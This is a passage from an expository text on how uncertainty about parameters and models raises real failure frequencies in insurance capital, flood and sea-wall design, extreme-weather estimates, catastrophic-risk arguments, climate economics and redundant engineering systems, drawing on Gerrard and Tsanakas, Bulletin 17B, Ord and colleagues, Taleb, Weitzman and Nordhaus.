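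### Why fat tails make no difference to the frequency

The table has one column for both the exponential distribution, which is thin-tailed, and the Pareto distribution, which is a power law. Given the previous section's emphasis on the tail, readers would expect the Pareto to do worse.

The logarithm of a Pareto variable is exponential. Suppose one analyst fits a Pareto curve to a company's losses, measured in multiples of a known minimum, and a second fits an exponential curve to the logarithms of the same losses. They are estimating the same parameter from the same data, so the second analyst's threshold is the logarithm of the first's. The next loss exceeds the first threshold exactly when its logarithm exceeds the second, so the two methods fail equally often. The same argument applies to the normal and lognormal, and to any two distributions related by a strictly increasing transformation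 that doesn't involve the unknown parameters.

This fits the earlier finding that a system designed to fail 1 year in 10,000 under a power law fails about 1 year in 4,100 when the exponent is equally likely to be 2.5 or 3.5. A system designed for the same target under an exponential distribution fails exactly as often if the distribution's rate, 1/θ, is equally likely to be a sixth above or below the estimate.

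The tail affects how large a margin is needed to bring the failure frequency back to its target. With ten observations and a nominal failure frequency of 0.5 per cent, the threshold has to be 32 per cent higher for an exponential distribution, and for a Pareto distribution with exponent 2 it has to rise from about 14 to about 33 times the minimum. The table shows how these margins shrink as the record gets longer, assuming the estimated parameter equals the true one.

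| Past observations | Exponential: increase in threshold | Pareto, exponent 2: threshold as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 33 |
| 20 | 14.5% | 21 |
| 50 | 5.5% | 16.4 |
| 100 | 2.7% | 15.2 |
| No uncertainty | 0% | 14.1 |

With an exponent of 1, the threshold for ten observations would have to go from 200 times the minimum to about 1,080 times.

The failures also differ in size. When a company with exponentially distributed losses runs out of capital, its average shortfall equals its average loss. If the losses instead follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2, the average shortfall equals the threshold.

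### Two repairs

One way to bring the frequency back to its target is to aim at a stricter one. For exponential and Pareto losses, solving the formula backwards gives the confidence level

p* = 1 − exp{−n[(1−p)^(−1/n) − 1]}.

A company that sets its capital from ten observations has to use a calculated failure rate of 0.29 per cent to achieve a true rate of 1 per cent. To achieve a true rate of 0.1 per cent, it has to use a calculated rate of about 0.005 per cent, or 1 in 21,000.

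Gerrard and Tsanakas doubt that a regulator could run such a scheme. The regulator would need to know each company's distribution and the length of its record, and companies would probably think it unfair to be held to different confidence levels. A company might also find the reasoning odd, since its past losses are already known and its capital is fixed.

Their preferred repair changes the distribution and leaves the confidence level alone. It starts from a *prior*, a set of weights on the possible values of the parameter before any data arrive. They use weights proportional to 1/θ, which treat every doubling of θ alike. Bayes' rule then updates the weights with the recorded losses. Averaging the exceedance probability over the updated weights gives the *predictive distribution*, the distribution of the next loss with the doubt about θ included. If the past losses add up to S, the probability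 that the next one exceeds y is

[S/(S + y)]ⁿ.

This is a power law with exponent n. The losses are exponential, and the company knows this, but because it does not know their average, its forecast is fat-tailed. If the losses are normally distributed instead, the predictive distribution is a Student's t with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which is also fat-tailed.

The company then sets its capital from the predictive distribution at the original confidence level, which gives S[(1−p)^(−1/n) − 1], the same amount as the stricter confidence level p* gives. A regulator who now asks for the 99.5th percentile of the *estimated* loss distribution would only have to ask for the 99.5th percentile of the *predictive* distribution instead.

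The two repairs come from different ideas of probability, one about how often a method fails across many companies and the other about what one company should believe. They agree because the company fails exactly when the ratio S/(S + Y), where Y is the next loss, is below (1−p)^(1/n). Multiplying every loss by the same factor leaves this ratio unchanged, so its distribution doesn't depend on θ. The probability that the ratio is below any x between 0 and 1 is xⁿ, which gives a failure frequency of exactly 1 − p.

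Gerrard and Tsanakas show that a threshold set from the predictive distribution has the intended failure probability in every family where only the location and scale are unknown, and in increasing transformations of those families. The result depends on the prior. With ten exponentially distributed losses and a nominal failure rate of 1 per cent, a prior that gives every value of the mean θ the same weight produces a failure rate of 0.6 per cent, and a prior proportional to 1/θ² produces 1.5 per cent.

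For the sea wall, suppose that the average of 2 metres and the standard deviation of 0.5 metres were estimated from 50 years of tides. The estimated curve puts the 1-in-10,000 level at 3.86 metres, but towns that build to a level estimated this way will flood about 1 year in 3,500. Using the predictive distribution corrects the level to 4.03 metres, an increase of 17 centimetres. If the estimates come from only 20 years, towns with uncorrected walls flood about 1 year in 1,100, and the corrected level is 4.35 metres.

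The probability of failure has to be averaged over the uncertain parameters, because averaging the threshold corrects too little. In the exponential case with ten losses and a nominal failure rate of 0.5 per cent, the average of the plausible thresholds is 11 per cent above the uncorrected one, and companies that used it would still fail 0.98 per cent of the time. Fawcett found the same shortfall in simulations of storm and sea-surge levels, and recommends the predictive value for design. Jonathan (2021) also warns in *Return values* that the plausible ways of allowing for parameter uncertainty perform differently.

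The correction makes the failure rate right only on average across many systems. With ten exponentially distributed losses and a target of 0.5 per cent, about 23 per cent of the corrected thresholds are still too low, and the rest are high enough to make up for them.

### Expected probability in flood design

Hydrologists had been making this correction for decades before insurers took it up. A 1960 paper by L. R. Beard gave the formula for normal samples, which differs from the one above only slightly, in how the standard deviation is estimated. Bulletin 17B, the flood guidelines that the United States Geological Survey (USGS) published for American federal agencies in 1982, calls the expected failure frequency the *expected probability*. For a record of 20 years, a flood with a nominal probability of 1 per cent a year has an expected probability of 1.74 per cent.

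The bulletin explains the correction with an example of 20 river sites, each with ten years of data. At every site, the best estimate is that the river will exceed a certain level three times per century, for a total of 60 exceedances. But the estimates are uncertain, and the true rates might range from 0.1 to 20 per century. The total would then be about 90, with 57 of them at the five worst sites. At half or more of the sites, the river would exceed the level no more often than estimated.

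USGS treated the use of expected probability as a policy decision. The unadjusted curve remained the basic one, and agencies mostly applied the adjustment when they estimated annual flood damage or set design criteria. According to the bulletin, the adjusted figure will be too high more often than too low, but the adjustment is justified because underestimates do more damage. The same reasoning is said to apply at a single site, because whether a bet is fair depends on its expected return even if one makes it only once.

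The adjustment can be large on a real river. The US Army Corps of Engineers' manual *EM 1110-2-1415* (1993) analyzes 24 years of floods on Fishkill Creek in New York. The largest, in 1955, reached 8,800 cubic feet per second, and only one other exceeded 5,000.

| Chance in any year | Computed flood (cubic feet per second) | Flood with expected-probability adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4,960 | 5,210 |
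| 1% | 11,500 | 14,100 |
| 0.5% | 14,500 | 19,000 |
| 0.2% | 19,200 | 28,300 |

The adjustment raises the estimated 10-year flood by 5 per cent and the 500-year flood by 47 per cent. A flood the size of the unadjusted 500-year estimate is about a 200-year event after the adjustment.

USGS's *Guidelines for determining flood flow frequency*, known as Bulletin 17C, has since replaced 17B and introduced a method that can use floods whose size is known only to lie within some range. Using more of the historical evidence reduces the uncertainty, whereas the expected-probability adjustment only accounts for it.

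### Estimates of extreme weather

Many studies of heatwaves and rainstorms still use the uncorrected method. They fit a distribution to the yearly maxima by maximum likelihood and read off an event's *return period*, which is one divided by its yearly probability. Jewson, Sweeting and Jewson (2025), in *Reducing reliability bias in assessments of extreme weather risk using calibrating priors*, tested this method by simulation. They drew 5,000 artificial 50-year records from a known distribution, fitted the same family of distributions to each, and calculated how often values from the known distribution would exceed the estimated levels.

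They call the gap between the stated and actual frequency a *reliability bias*, and they found it in all 12 distributions they tried. The table shows it for the normal distribution and the generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution, which is the standard choice for yearly maxima and has a third parameter that controls the shape of its tail.

| Stated return period | Actual, normal | Actual, GEV |
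|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 40 years | 36 years |
| 100 years | 74 years | 59 years |
| 200 years | 135 years | 89 years |

In one illustration, a government manages 1,000 flood defences, each designed to fail with a probability of 1 per cent a year. The government would plan for ten failures a year, but if its engineers had fitted generalised extreme value (GEV) distributions to 50 years of data, it should expect about 17.

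*Maximum Likelihood and Calibrating Prior Prediction Reliability Bias Reference Charts* (2025) extends the calculation to 18 models and to records of 5 to 200 years. In one of its GEV examples, an event estimated from ten years of data to occur once in 500 years occurs about once in 15 to 20 years. Some fitted GEV curves also have an upper limit, above which the modelled probability is zero. With ten years of data and one extra parameter for a trend, the next observation exceeds that limit about 5 per cent of the time.

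The remedy is again a predictive distribution. Jewson and colleagues use the term *calibrating prior* for a prior chosen to make the stated and actual frequencies match. An exact match is possible when only location and scale are unknown, but not for the GEV, because changing the units of measurement can't alter the shape of its tail. By trial and error, they found a workable substitute that combines the usual prior for the scale with equal weights for all values of the shape. With this prior, the frequencies matched almost perfectly with 100 years of data and less well with 25. In some of the 25-year tests, a simpler family with an exact prior gave more reliable predictions than the GEV, even though the data came from a GEV distribution.

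They then returned to a much-studied case, the 2018 heatwave at De Bilt in the Netherlands. A GEV distribution fitted by maximum likelihood to 122 years of temperatures gave the heatwave a return period of 90 years in the climate of 2022. The three models they preferred, all with calibrating priors, gave between 34 and 52 years. One of the three was the same GEV model, so allowing for parameter uncertainty alone made the heatwave look much less rare, even with more than a century of data.

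### What the correction assumes

All these corrections assume that the analyst has the right family of distributions and that the next loss comes from the same distribution as the past ones. Gerrard and Tsanakas say that their figures may be a best case, since doubt about the family could raise the failure rate further. Pooling data with other companies lengthens the record, but this helps only if the others face similar losses, and it gives all of them the same errors.

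A changing climate breaks the second assumption, and correcting for it makes the record less informative. Dropping old years that no longer represent the present leaves fewer observations, while keeping them and modelling the change adds parameters to estimate. In the *Reference Charts*, when a GEV distribution is fitted to 100 years of data, the nominal 200-year event occurs about once in 130 years. If the distribution's location, scale and shape can all drift, it has six parameters instead of three, and the nominal 200-year event occurs about once in 70 years.

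## When the model itself may be wrong

The corrections for a short record work only if the engineer chose the right family of distributions and did the sums correctly. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied what follows when either may have gone wrong. Their subject was the gravest risks, such as an asteroid impact or a physics experiment that destroys the Earth. An expert who calculates that a disaster has a probability of one in a billion has really given its probability on the condition that the calculation is sound. Write X for the disaster and A for the argument being sound. The probability of the disaster is then

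P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at 10⁻⁹. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report is seriously flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of the disaster if it is. The possibility of a flaw then contributes 10⁻⁶ to the risk, bringing the total to just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong, so refining its estimate to 10⁻¹² would hardly change the total.

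The same calculation applies to a sea wall. If the yearly highest sea levels follow a normal distribution, the sea passes a wall five standard deviations above their average about 1 year in 3.5 million. Suppose the engineer allows a 1 per cent chance that they instead follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation. Under that distribution the wall fails 1 year in 618, so the combined yearly probability of failure is about 1 in 61,000, or 57 times the probability under the normal distribution alone. Raising the wall to six standard deviations would divide the normal probability by 290, but the combined one by only 1.7. For a wall at three standard deviations, the same 1 per cent chance raises the probability of failure by only 4 per cent.

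Doubt about the model raises an extremely low probability estimate, because almost any other value is higher, and it likewise lowers an estimate close to certainty. For ordinary probabilities, Ord and colleagues accept that a flaw might just as well have made the estimate too high as too low.

### How often arguments fail

Evidence on how often scientific papers contain serious flaws is indirect. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research. One statistical estimate is that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat such rates as a minimum, because many flaws go unnoticed or do not warrant a retraction. They concede that errors may be less common in the hard sciences than in medicine.

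They divide the ways an argument can fail into theory, model and calculation:

- Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years from the rate at which it loses heat. The physics of the day did not include radioactive decay, which also heats the planet, so the theory was inadequate.
- The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7.
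- NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

Parameter uncertainty covers only part of the second category. Calculation errors are common even where lives are at stake. Studies of hospitals suggest that 1 to 2 per cent of the drug doses given are wrong. Ord and colleagues think 1 in 1,000 is a reasonable estimate of the chance of a mistake per simple calculation for risk analysts, who are probably more careful than hospital staff and have more time.

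A safety analysis of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York, put the chance of producing a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 per cent, about 1.5 million times the calculated risk. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap. The argument relied on planets and stars having survived natural collisions, but observers would find that their own planet had survived even in a universe where most did not. Correcting for this lowered the estimate to less than 1 in a trillion per year, so a flaw in a safety argument does not necessarily mean that the danger is greater.

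*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives a more extreme figure. At a conference in Oxford, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the probability that the Large Hadron Collider would make a catastrophic black hole below 10⁻⁴⁰. That number would be justified only if the argument behind it were almost certain to be right. Mangano's published analysis with Steven Giddings gave no probability but offered several arguments that the collider was safe. Several theories imply that such black holes would evaporate. If they did not, they would probably also keep their electric charge, and we would already know from cosmic rays that charged ones are harmless. If they were stable and neutral, the dangerous ones would have destroyed white dwarf stars that astronomers can still see.

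Ord and colleagues praise this structure because a second independent argument makes it less likely that the whole case is flawed, but they still think the collider's safety case needed more work. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that the collider would destroy the Earth if the argument were flawed would have to be below 0.15 per cent.

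That conditional chance is the weakest part of the method because, as Ord and colleagues admit, nobody has much idea what value to give it. In the first example, lowering it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million reduces the total from 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁹, only twice the reported figure. The engineer at the sea wall can use alternative distributions to estimate it. Ord and colleagues also apply the argument to their own paper. Even with a 90 per cent chance that their method is wrong and the report's 10⁻⁹ should stand, the remaining 10 per cent raises the estimate to about 10⁻⁷.

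### Errors about errors

The probability that a model is flawed is itself an estimate, and so is any figure for how wrong that estimate might be. Taleb's 2012 paper on why the future has thicker tails than the past is about this regress. *Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2019) develops the mathematics.

Suppose a normal stressor has an estimated standard deviation of s, but the true value is equally likely to be higher or lower by a proportion e. This gives two branches, with standard deviations of s(1 + e) and s(1 − e). A second layer of doubt splits each branch again by the same proportion. If e is 10 per cent, the four branches have standard deviations of 1.21, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.81 times s. After n layers there are 2ⁿ equally likely branches, and their standard deviations still average s.

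The average variance does not stay at s². Each layer multiplies it by the average of (1 + e)² and (1 − e)², which is 1 + e², so after n layers the variance is

s²(1 + e²)ⁿ.

This grows without limit as layers are added, however small e is. The tails also fatten, as they did with a single layer of doubt. The table gives the probability of exceeding a threshold as a multiple of the original normal probability.

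| Error rate per layer | Layers | Threshold 3s | Threshold 5s | Threshold 10s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 1.02 | 1.16 | 7 |
| 1% | 25 | 1.09 | 1.94 | 3,347 |
| 10% | 5 | 2.74 | 146 | 1.1 × 10¹² |
| 10% | 10 | 4.43 | 805 | 9.0 × 10¹⁵ |
| 10% | 25 | 8.64 | 5,321 | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ |

The preprint of the 2019 paper swaps the captions of its two tables, and its text makes the same mistake by giving 3.6 × 10¹⁸ as the ratio for an error rate of 1 per cent. Recomputing the formula for five layers of 10 per cent and a threshold of 3s gives 2.74, which confirms the error. Taleb's 2012 version has the same numbers with the right labels. The largest ratio is less dramatic than it looks because it multiplies a probability of about 8 in 10²⁴, which gives about 1 in 36,000.

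Taleb and Cirillo also consider error rates that shrink from layer to layer. If the first rate is 20 per cent and each later one is nine-tenths of the one before, the variance never passes 1.23s², even with infinitely many layers. The kurtosis approaches about 6.5, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. The tails are fatter than the engineer assumed, but every moment is finite.

### What the explosion depends on

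The variance becomes infinite only if the squares of the error rates add up to infinity. They do if the rates stay constant, grow, or shrink slowly enough, but not if the rates shrink by a fixed proportion at each layer. At 10 per cent a layer, the variance doubles after 70 layers. Taleb and Cirillo write that a rate of 0.00001 per cent is enough to make the variance infinite, but at that rate the variance takes 69 trillion layers to double.

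How the layers combine matters even more. Taleb and Cirillo describe the second layer as doubt about the error rate, but their formula treats it as a second error in the standard deviation itself. If the engineer thinks a 10 per cent error might really be 9 or 11 per cent, the standard deviation lies between 0.89s and 1.11s, whereas their formula gives a range of 0.81s to 1.21s. In 2012 Taleb also worked through the version with doubt about the error rate and called its effect "very mild". With 10 per cent at every level, the variance approaches about 1.01s² and the standard deviation never exceeds about 1.11s, so the tail stays thin. A constant error rate therefore leads to infinite variance only when each new layer is another error in the standard deviation itself.

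The result also requires each layer to preserve the average standard deviation. If each layer instead preserves the average variance, an alternative Taleb mentions, the variance stays constant and only the kurtosis grows.

Even in the multiplying tree, adding layers without limit eventually makes exceeding a fixed threshold less likely. An overestimate of 10 per cent followed by an underestimate of 10 per cent leaves the standard deviation at 0.99 of its starting value, so the typical branch slowly shrinks towards zero. A few branches with enormous values keep the average from shrinking, and they become rarer as their values grow. At a threshold of 3s, the probability of exceedance rises from 1 in 740 to a peak of about 1 in 37 at some 200 layers, then falls below one in a million after 10,000 layers. With infinitely many layers, the stressor would almost certainly equal its mean, yet its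 variance would be infinite.

Somebody therefore has to decide where to stop. Taleb accepts this as long as the person declares the choice as an assumption made in advance, which statistics cannot justify, and *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* repeats that condition. In 2012 Taleb suggested using constant error rates for anything that involves forecasting, and shrinking ones for conventional sampling from plainly thin-tailed populations. But the stopping point greatly affects the answer. With 10 per cent errors and a threshold of 5s, five layers give a failure probability of 1 in 24,000 and 25 layers give 1 in 660. No record of floods could show which number of layers is right. Together, the layers amount to a single distribution for the standard deviation, so an engineer could state that distribution directly and defend it.

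### From uncertain precision to a fat tail

Taleb and Cirillo's other derivation replaces the tree with a general sequence of errors. It works with the *precision*, which is one divided by the variance. They multiply the estimated precision by (1 + ε₁)(1 + ε₂) and so on, where each ε is a random error with an average of zero. The logarithm of this product is a sum of many small, independent terms, so it is approximately normal, and the precision is therefore approximately lognormal.

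Averaging normal curves over a lognormal precision gives no simple formula. Replacing the lognormal with a gamma distribution that has the same ratio of standard deviation to mean gives a Student's t distribution with 2/(exp(S²) − 1) degrees of freedom, where S² is the sum of the variances of the errors. The gamma and lognormal distributions are much alike in the middle. With 25 layers of 10 per cent error, S² is 0.25 and there are about seven degrees of freedom. Beyond about 70 layers there are fewer than two, and the variance is infinite.

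Using a gamma distribution for the precision instead of a lognormal simplifies the algebra, but it also produces the power law. With a lognormal precision, the stressor has finite moments of every order, so its tail is fatter than normal but is not a power law. Taleb and Cirillo call the gamma a lower bound because the lognormal has the heavier right tail. But the right tail corresponds to high precision, which means a calm sea. Extreme floods come from precisions close to zero, where the gamma puts far more weight than the lognormal.

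A more modest claim still holds, that uncertainty about the uncertainty estimate itself can fatten a forecast's tails beyond what the predictive distribution already does. Taleb and Cirillo mean this when they say that the future is fatter-tailed than the past. Their statement is about the distribution a forecaster should use, and the sea itself may well keep behaving as it always has.

Taleb and Cirillo go too far in their 2019 paper when they conclude that a probability estimated as exactly zero, with a symmetric error of 1 per cent, must be at least 1 per cent. An error around zero can only be upward, as Taleb pointed out in 2012, so it cannot be symmetric. If the true probability lies between zero and 1 per cent, then 1 per cent is its maximum, not its minimum, and the average is 0.5 per cent if all values in that range are equally likely. If the 1 per cent is instead the chance that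 the estimate is wrong, Ord and colleagues' formula gives 1 per cent multiplied by the probability of the event in that case, which is also at most 1 per cent.

### The dismal theorem

A flooded town's losses are limited to what it has. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman studied the effect of uncertainty about scale when the possible loss has no clear limit, using climate change as his example. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he asked how much people should give up today to secure one extra unit of consumption in about two centuries.

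An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less. Economists usually treat its worth as proportional to C^(−η), where C is consumption and η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much when consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, and 10,000 times as much when it falls to a hundredth.

Weitzman assumed that the logarithm of future consumption is normally distributed and that people must learn its standard deviation from a limited number of observations. As with the insurers, the predictive distribution is then a Student's t. The probability of a fall in log consumption declines only as a power of the fall's size, while the value of an extra unit of consumption rises exponentially with it. The rise in value eventually outpaces the decline in probability, so the expected value of the extra unit is infinite, however many observations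 people have. If they knew the standard deviation, it would be finite.

To remove the infinity, Weitzman put a floor under consumption. He based the floor on how much society would pay to reduce the chance of its own destruction, by analogy with the value economists place on preventing one death. With η at 2, a value of 100 times yearly consumption per person puts the floor at about 1 per cent of present consumption, and a value of 1,000 times puts it at about 0.1 per cent. The *dismal theorem* is that as this value grows without limit, so does the expected worth of the extra unit. Weitzman thought that cutting off the tail does not help much, because the answer then depends on where one cuts.

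The strength of the result depends on how much evidence people have. Lowering the floor from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent of today's consumption makes the possible fall in log consumption 1.5 times as large. In the far tail of a power law with exponent 10, a fall that large is 58 times less likely, but an extra unit of consumption at the floor is worth 100 times as much, so the deeper disasters matter more. With an exponent of 50, which corresponds to more evidence, the worth rises faster than the probability falls only when consumption is below about a hundred-billionth of today's. Weitzman acknowledges that, for any fixed floor, enough data bring the estimate to its true value. But he argues that nobody knows the proper floor for the climate, and that the data are few.

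For illustration, he assumed a 5 per cent chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet by more than 10°C, and a 1 per cent chance of more than 20°C. He based these figures on 22 studies cited in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2007 assessment and on a rough allowance for gases that warming itself would release. He called the estimates crude and said his argument did not depend on precise ones.

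### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who built some of the first cost-benefit models of climate policy, responded the same year in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). He accepted that the choice of distribution matters but argued that the theorem's conditions are too limited to cover a wide range of uncertain situations. His *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) set out the case in more detail.

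The theorem requires the harm from lost consumption to become infinite as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus pointed out that a society with such preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact were 10⁻¹,⁰⁰⁰,⁰⁰⁰. Real societies tolerate tiny risks of disaster when removing them would be ruinously expensive. The theorem also does not model policy choices. If nothing can be done about the worst outcomes, they may not affect the comparison between policies, even when they account for most of the expected loss.

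Nordhaus then looked for a limit on warming. Ice cores from Vostok in Antarctica record 400,000 years of temperatures and carbon dioxide levels. The simple relation between the two exaggerates how much carbon dioxide warms the planet, because warming also releases carbon dioxide. This relation can therefore serve as an upper bound, and he suggested cutting off the distribution at about 12°C of warming per doubling of carbon dioxide.

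Nordhaus also examined economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Falls in output per person followed a power law with an exponent of about 4.2, or 2.4 (give or take 0.75) for falls of more than 70 per cent. He calculated that with an exponent of 3, the expected worth of an extra unit of consumption would be infinite only if η were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally find. But the exponent he plots is the slope of the cumulative distribution, so the limit for η is the exponent itself, 3. The exponent for the largest collapses is close to the value of 2 that Weitzman used for η. Collapses of single countries may also be a poor guide to a worldwide one, since a single country's neighbours can trade with it and send aid.

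Nordhaus also objected to averaging the 95th percentiles of the 22 studies. He argued that this overstates the uncertainty, because combining independent evidence should narrow it. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, replied that most climate scientists would regard the studies as different models rather than repeated draws from one, and that even a 2 per cent chance of such warming was disturbing. Even a firm limit on temperature would not settle the matter for Weitzman, because the damage at high temperatures is so poorly understood. The usual models fitted a damage formula to small warming and extended it to large warming. Weitzman also noted that Nordhaus's model used the utility formula Nordhaus criticised, and took this as evidence that the model's results depended on a choice of formula.

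Nordhaus has the stronger argument about infinity, which comes from outcomes that no record or physical theory describes. But he replaces the infinite tail using bounds and formulas that are themselves uncertain, and the choice of bounds and formulas affects how much society should spend.

### A method without probabilities

Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed a method called *info-gap* for cases where people cannot say how likely various errors are. *Probabilistic Reliability with Info-Gap Uncertainty* (Ben-Haim, 2024) applies it to failure probabilities. The designer starts with a best estimate and considers a set of alternatives around it. The set grows with a number h, which measures how far the truth may lie from the estimate. The designer does not assign probabilities to values of h or name an overall worst case. Instead, the designer decides what performance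 is acceptable and finds the largest h at which even the worst alternative meets that requirement. Ben-Haim calls this h the *robustness* of the design.

Suppose the town behind the sea wall will accept a flood probability of up to 1 in 100 a year. The wall meets this requirement as long as the standard deviation, estimated at 0.5 metres, is no more than 0.645 metres, so its robustness is 0.145 metres, or 29 per cent of the estimate. A wall 2 metres above the average, instead of 1.5, would tolerate an error of 72 per cent. If the town instead requires the 1 in 740 calculated from the estimate, the first wall has no robustness, because any increase in the standard deviation breaks the requirement. Ben-Haim makes this a general rule that a design has no robustness if it is required to perform as well as the best estimate predicts.

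The method can also reverse a choice between investments. Ben-Haim compares one with an average return of 4 per cent and a standard deviation of 2.5 per cent to another with an average return of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of 3 per cent. On the best estimates, the first has the smaller extreme loss. But when the normal curve may be badly wrong in the tail, the second can tolerate a larger error before its extreme loss exceeds the same acceptable level.

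The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich, the method's best-known critic, argues that it is a version of an old rule, choosing the option with the best worst case, applied only near the estimate. If the uncertainty is severe, the estimate may be far from the truth, and a search that spreads outward from it may never reach the cases that matter. For example, neither wall's robustness figure helps a town where the true standard deviation is 1 metre.

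A designer must also decide how to measure distance from the estimate, for example how large an error in the mean counts as equal to a given error in the spread. When a curve is uncertain, Ben-Haim suggests using engineering judgment, analogy and a comparison of equivalent risks.

The town also needs probability to judge whether it is enough for the wall to withstand a 29 per cent error in the standard deviation. With a century of normally distributed data, the typical error is about 7 per cent, roughly a quarter of what the wall can withstand. With ten years of data, the typical error is about 24 per cent, only slightly less than the wall can withstand.

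## Shared errors, redundancy and long exposure

An engineer's uncertainty about a bridge does not weaken it, so the claim that uncertainty makes it "more likely to fail" needs care. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, give the example of a structure whose strength is normally distributed with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, under a load with an average of 20 and a standard deviation of 4. The probability that the load exceeds the strength is 1 in 374, but in practice nobody knows these averages exactly. If the average strength is equally likely to be 45 or 55, the probability of failure is either 1 in 99 or 1 in 1,730.

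One of these two figures is the structure's *physical chance* of failing, the frequency with which it would fail if the same conditions recurred many times. The engineer's doubt doesn't change that chance, but an engineer who can't tell which figure is right should assign the average, 1 in 187, which is twice the 1 in 374 calculated from a strength of 50. A test of the material could later move this probability towards either figure without changing the structure. Across many structures with errors of this kind, 1 in 187 is also the expected failure frequency. Taleb and Douady's claim can hold for the observer's probability and for the expected failure frequency, but it is false for the physical chance of any particular bridge.

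Engineers call randomness in the world *aleatory* uncertainty and lack of knowledge *epistemic* uncertainty. Li and colleagues treat randomness as a property of the structure that remains however much data one collects, and lack of knowledge as a property of the observer that can shrink as data arrive. The boundary may be less firm. Lecture slides by Chabridon (2020), which cite Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's paper *Aleatory or epistemic? Does it matter?* (2009), treat it as more the analyst's choice than a fact of nature. For example, the strength of the concrete in a planned bridge is random because it varies from batch to batch. Once the bridge is standing, its concrete has a definite strength, which an engineer can estimate by drilling out samples.

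How the analyst divides uncertainty between random variation and lack of knowledge does not change the average failure probability for one bridge in one year. The division matters when one unknown quantity affects many bridges, or one bridge over many years. The outcomes are then linked, so multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent gives the wrong answer.

*Interpretation of probability in structural safety* (Vrouwenvelder, Beck and colleagues, 2025) reports that after more than fifty years of using failure probabilities, engineers still disagree about what the numbers mean and how closely they should match observed failures. The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS) publishes standard distributions for loads and material strengths, and its *Annex D* considers three ways to interpret the failure probabilities calculated from them. Interpreting them as plain frequencies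 would take far more data than structural engineers have. Treating them as a formal device, useful because its designs resemble older ones that succeeded, would make the numbers themselves meaningless. JCSS prefers to treat them as degrees of belief that should prove right on average over many decisions, as long as the judgement behind them is not systematically optimistic or pessimistic. They still leave out gross errors, which JCSS names as one of the main reasons why actual failure frequencies differ from calculated ones.

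### One error in many systems

Suppose a country's reactors use a thousand backup pumps of the same design. Engineers think there is a 90 per cent chance that a pump's yearly failure probability is 0.0001 and a 10 per cent chance that a design flaw makes it 0.0091. The average is 0.001, so they should expect one failure a year among the thousand pumps.

The average is the right figure for this purpose. Lewis (1985), in *Medians and Means in Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, criticised the practice of adding up the medians of uncertain accident probabilities across accident sequences or reactors. The median here is 0.0001, and adding it up over a thousand pumps would give one failure in ten years.

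The average does not show how the failures are spread over time. If the failure probability were known to be 0.001, the chance of five or more failures in a year would be about 0.4 per cent. Because the pumps share a design, and therefore any flaw in it, the chance is about 9.5 per cent. The chance of a year without any failure is also higher, at 81 per cent instead of 37.

This clustering weakens redundancy, the practice of installing a second system in case the first one fails. Take two of these pumps, each facing its own stresses, so that no single shock can break both. If p is their common failure probability, both fail in the same year with probability p². The engineer has to average this over the possible values of p:

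average of p² = (average of p)² + variance of p.

If p is known to be 0.001, both pumps fail together about once in a million years. Uncertainty about p adds its variance, 0.00000729, to the probability of a joint failure, which makes it 8.3 times as likely, or about once in 121,000 years. One pump's failure is evidence of a flawed design. It raises the probability of a flaw from 10 to 91 per cent, and the other pump's chance of failing from 0.001 to 0.0083. Three pumps fail together 75 times as often as they would if p were known to be 0.001. If the pumps came from different makers and the doubts about them were unrelated, two would again fail together about once in a million years.

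The same formula applies to software. Engineers sometimes have separate teams write versions of a program for the same task and run them side by side. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes the work of Eckhardt and Lee, who assumed that some inputs are harder than others, so a program is more likely to fail on them. The versions then fail together more often than independent programs would, because they tend to fail on the same hard inputs. The excess depends on the variance of the difficulty, which takes the place of the variance from the engineer's doubt in the pump example.

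Using different designs can reduce the problem. Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky explain in *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity* that identical channels in a safety system protect it against physical breakdowns but not against a design fault that they all contain. Nuclear plants commonly use diverse channels for this reason. Two designs can even fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, provided the conditions that defeat one are easy for the other. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini found clear evidence that diversity makes software more reliable but no agreement about how much.

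### One system over many years

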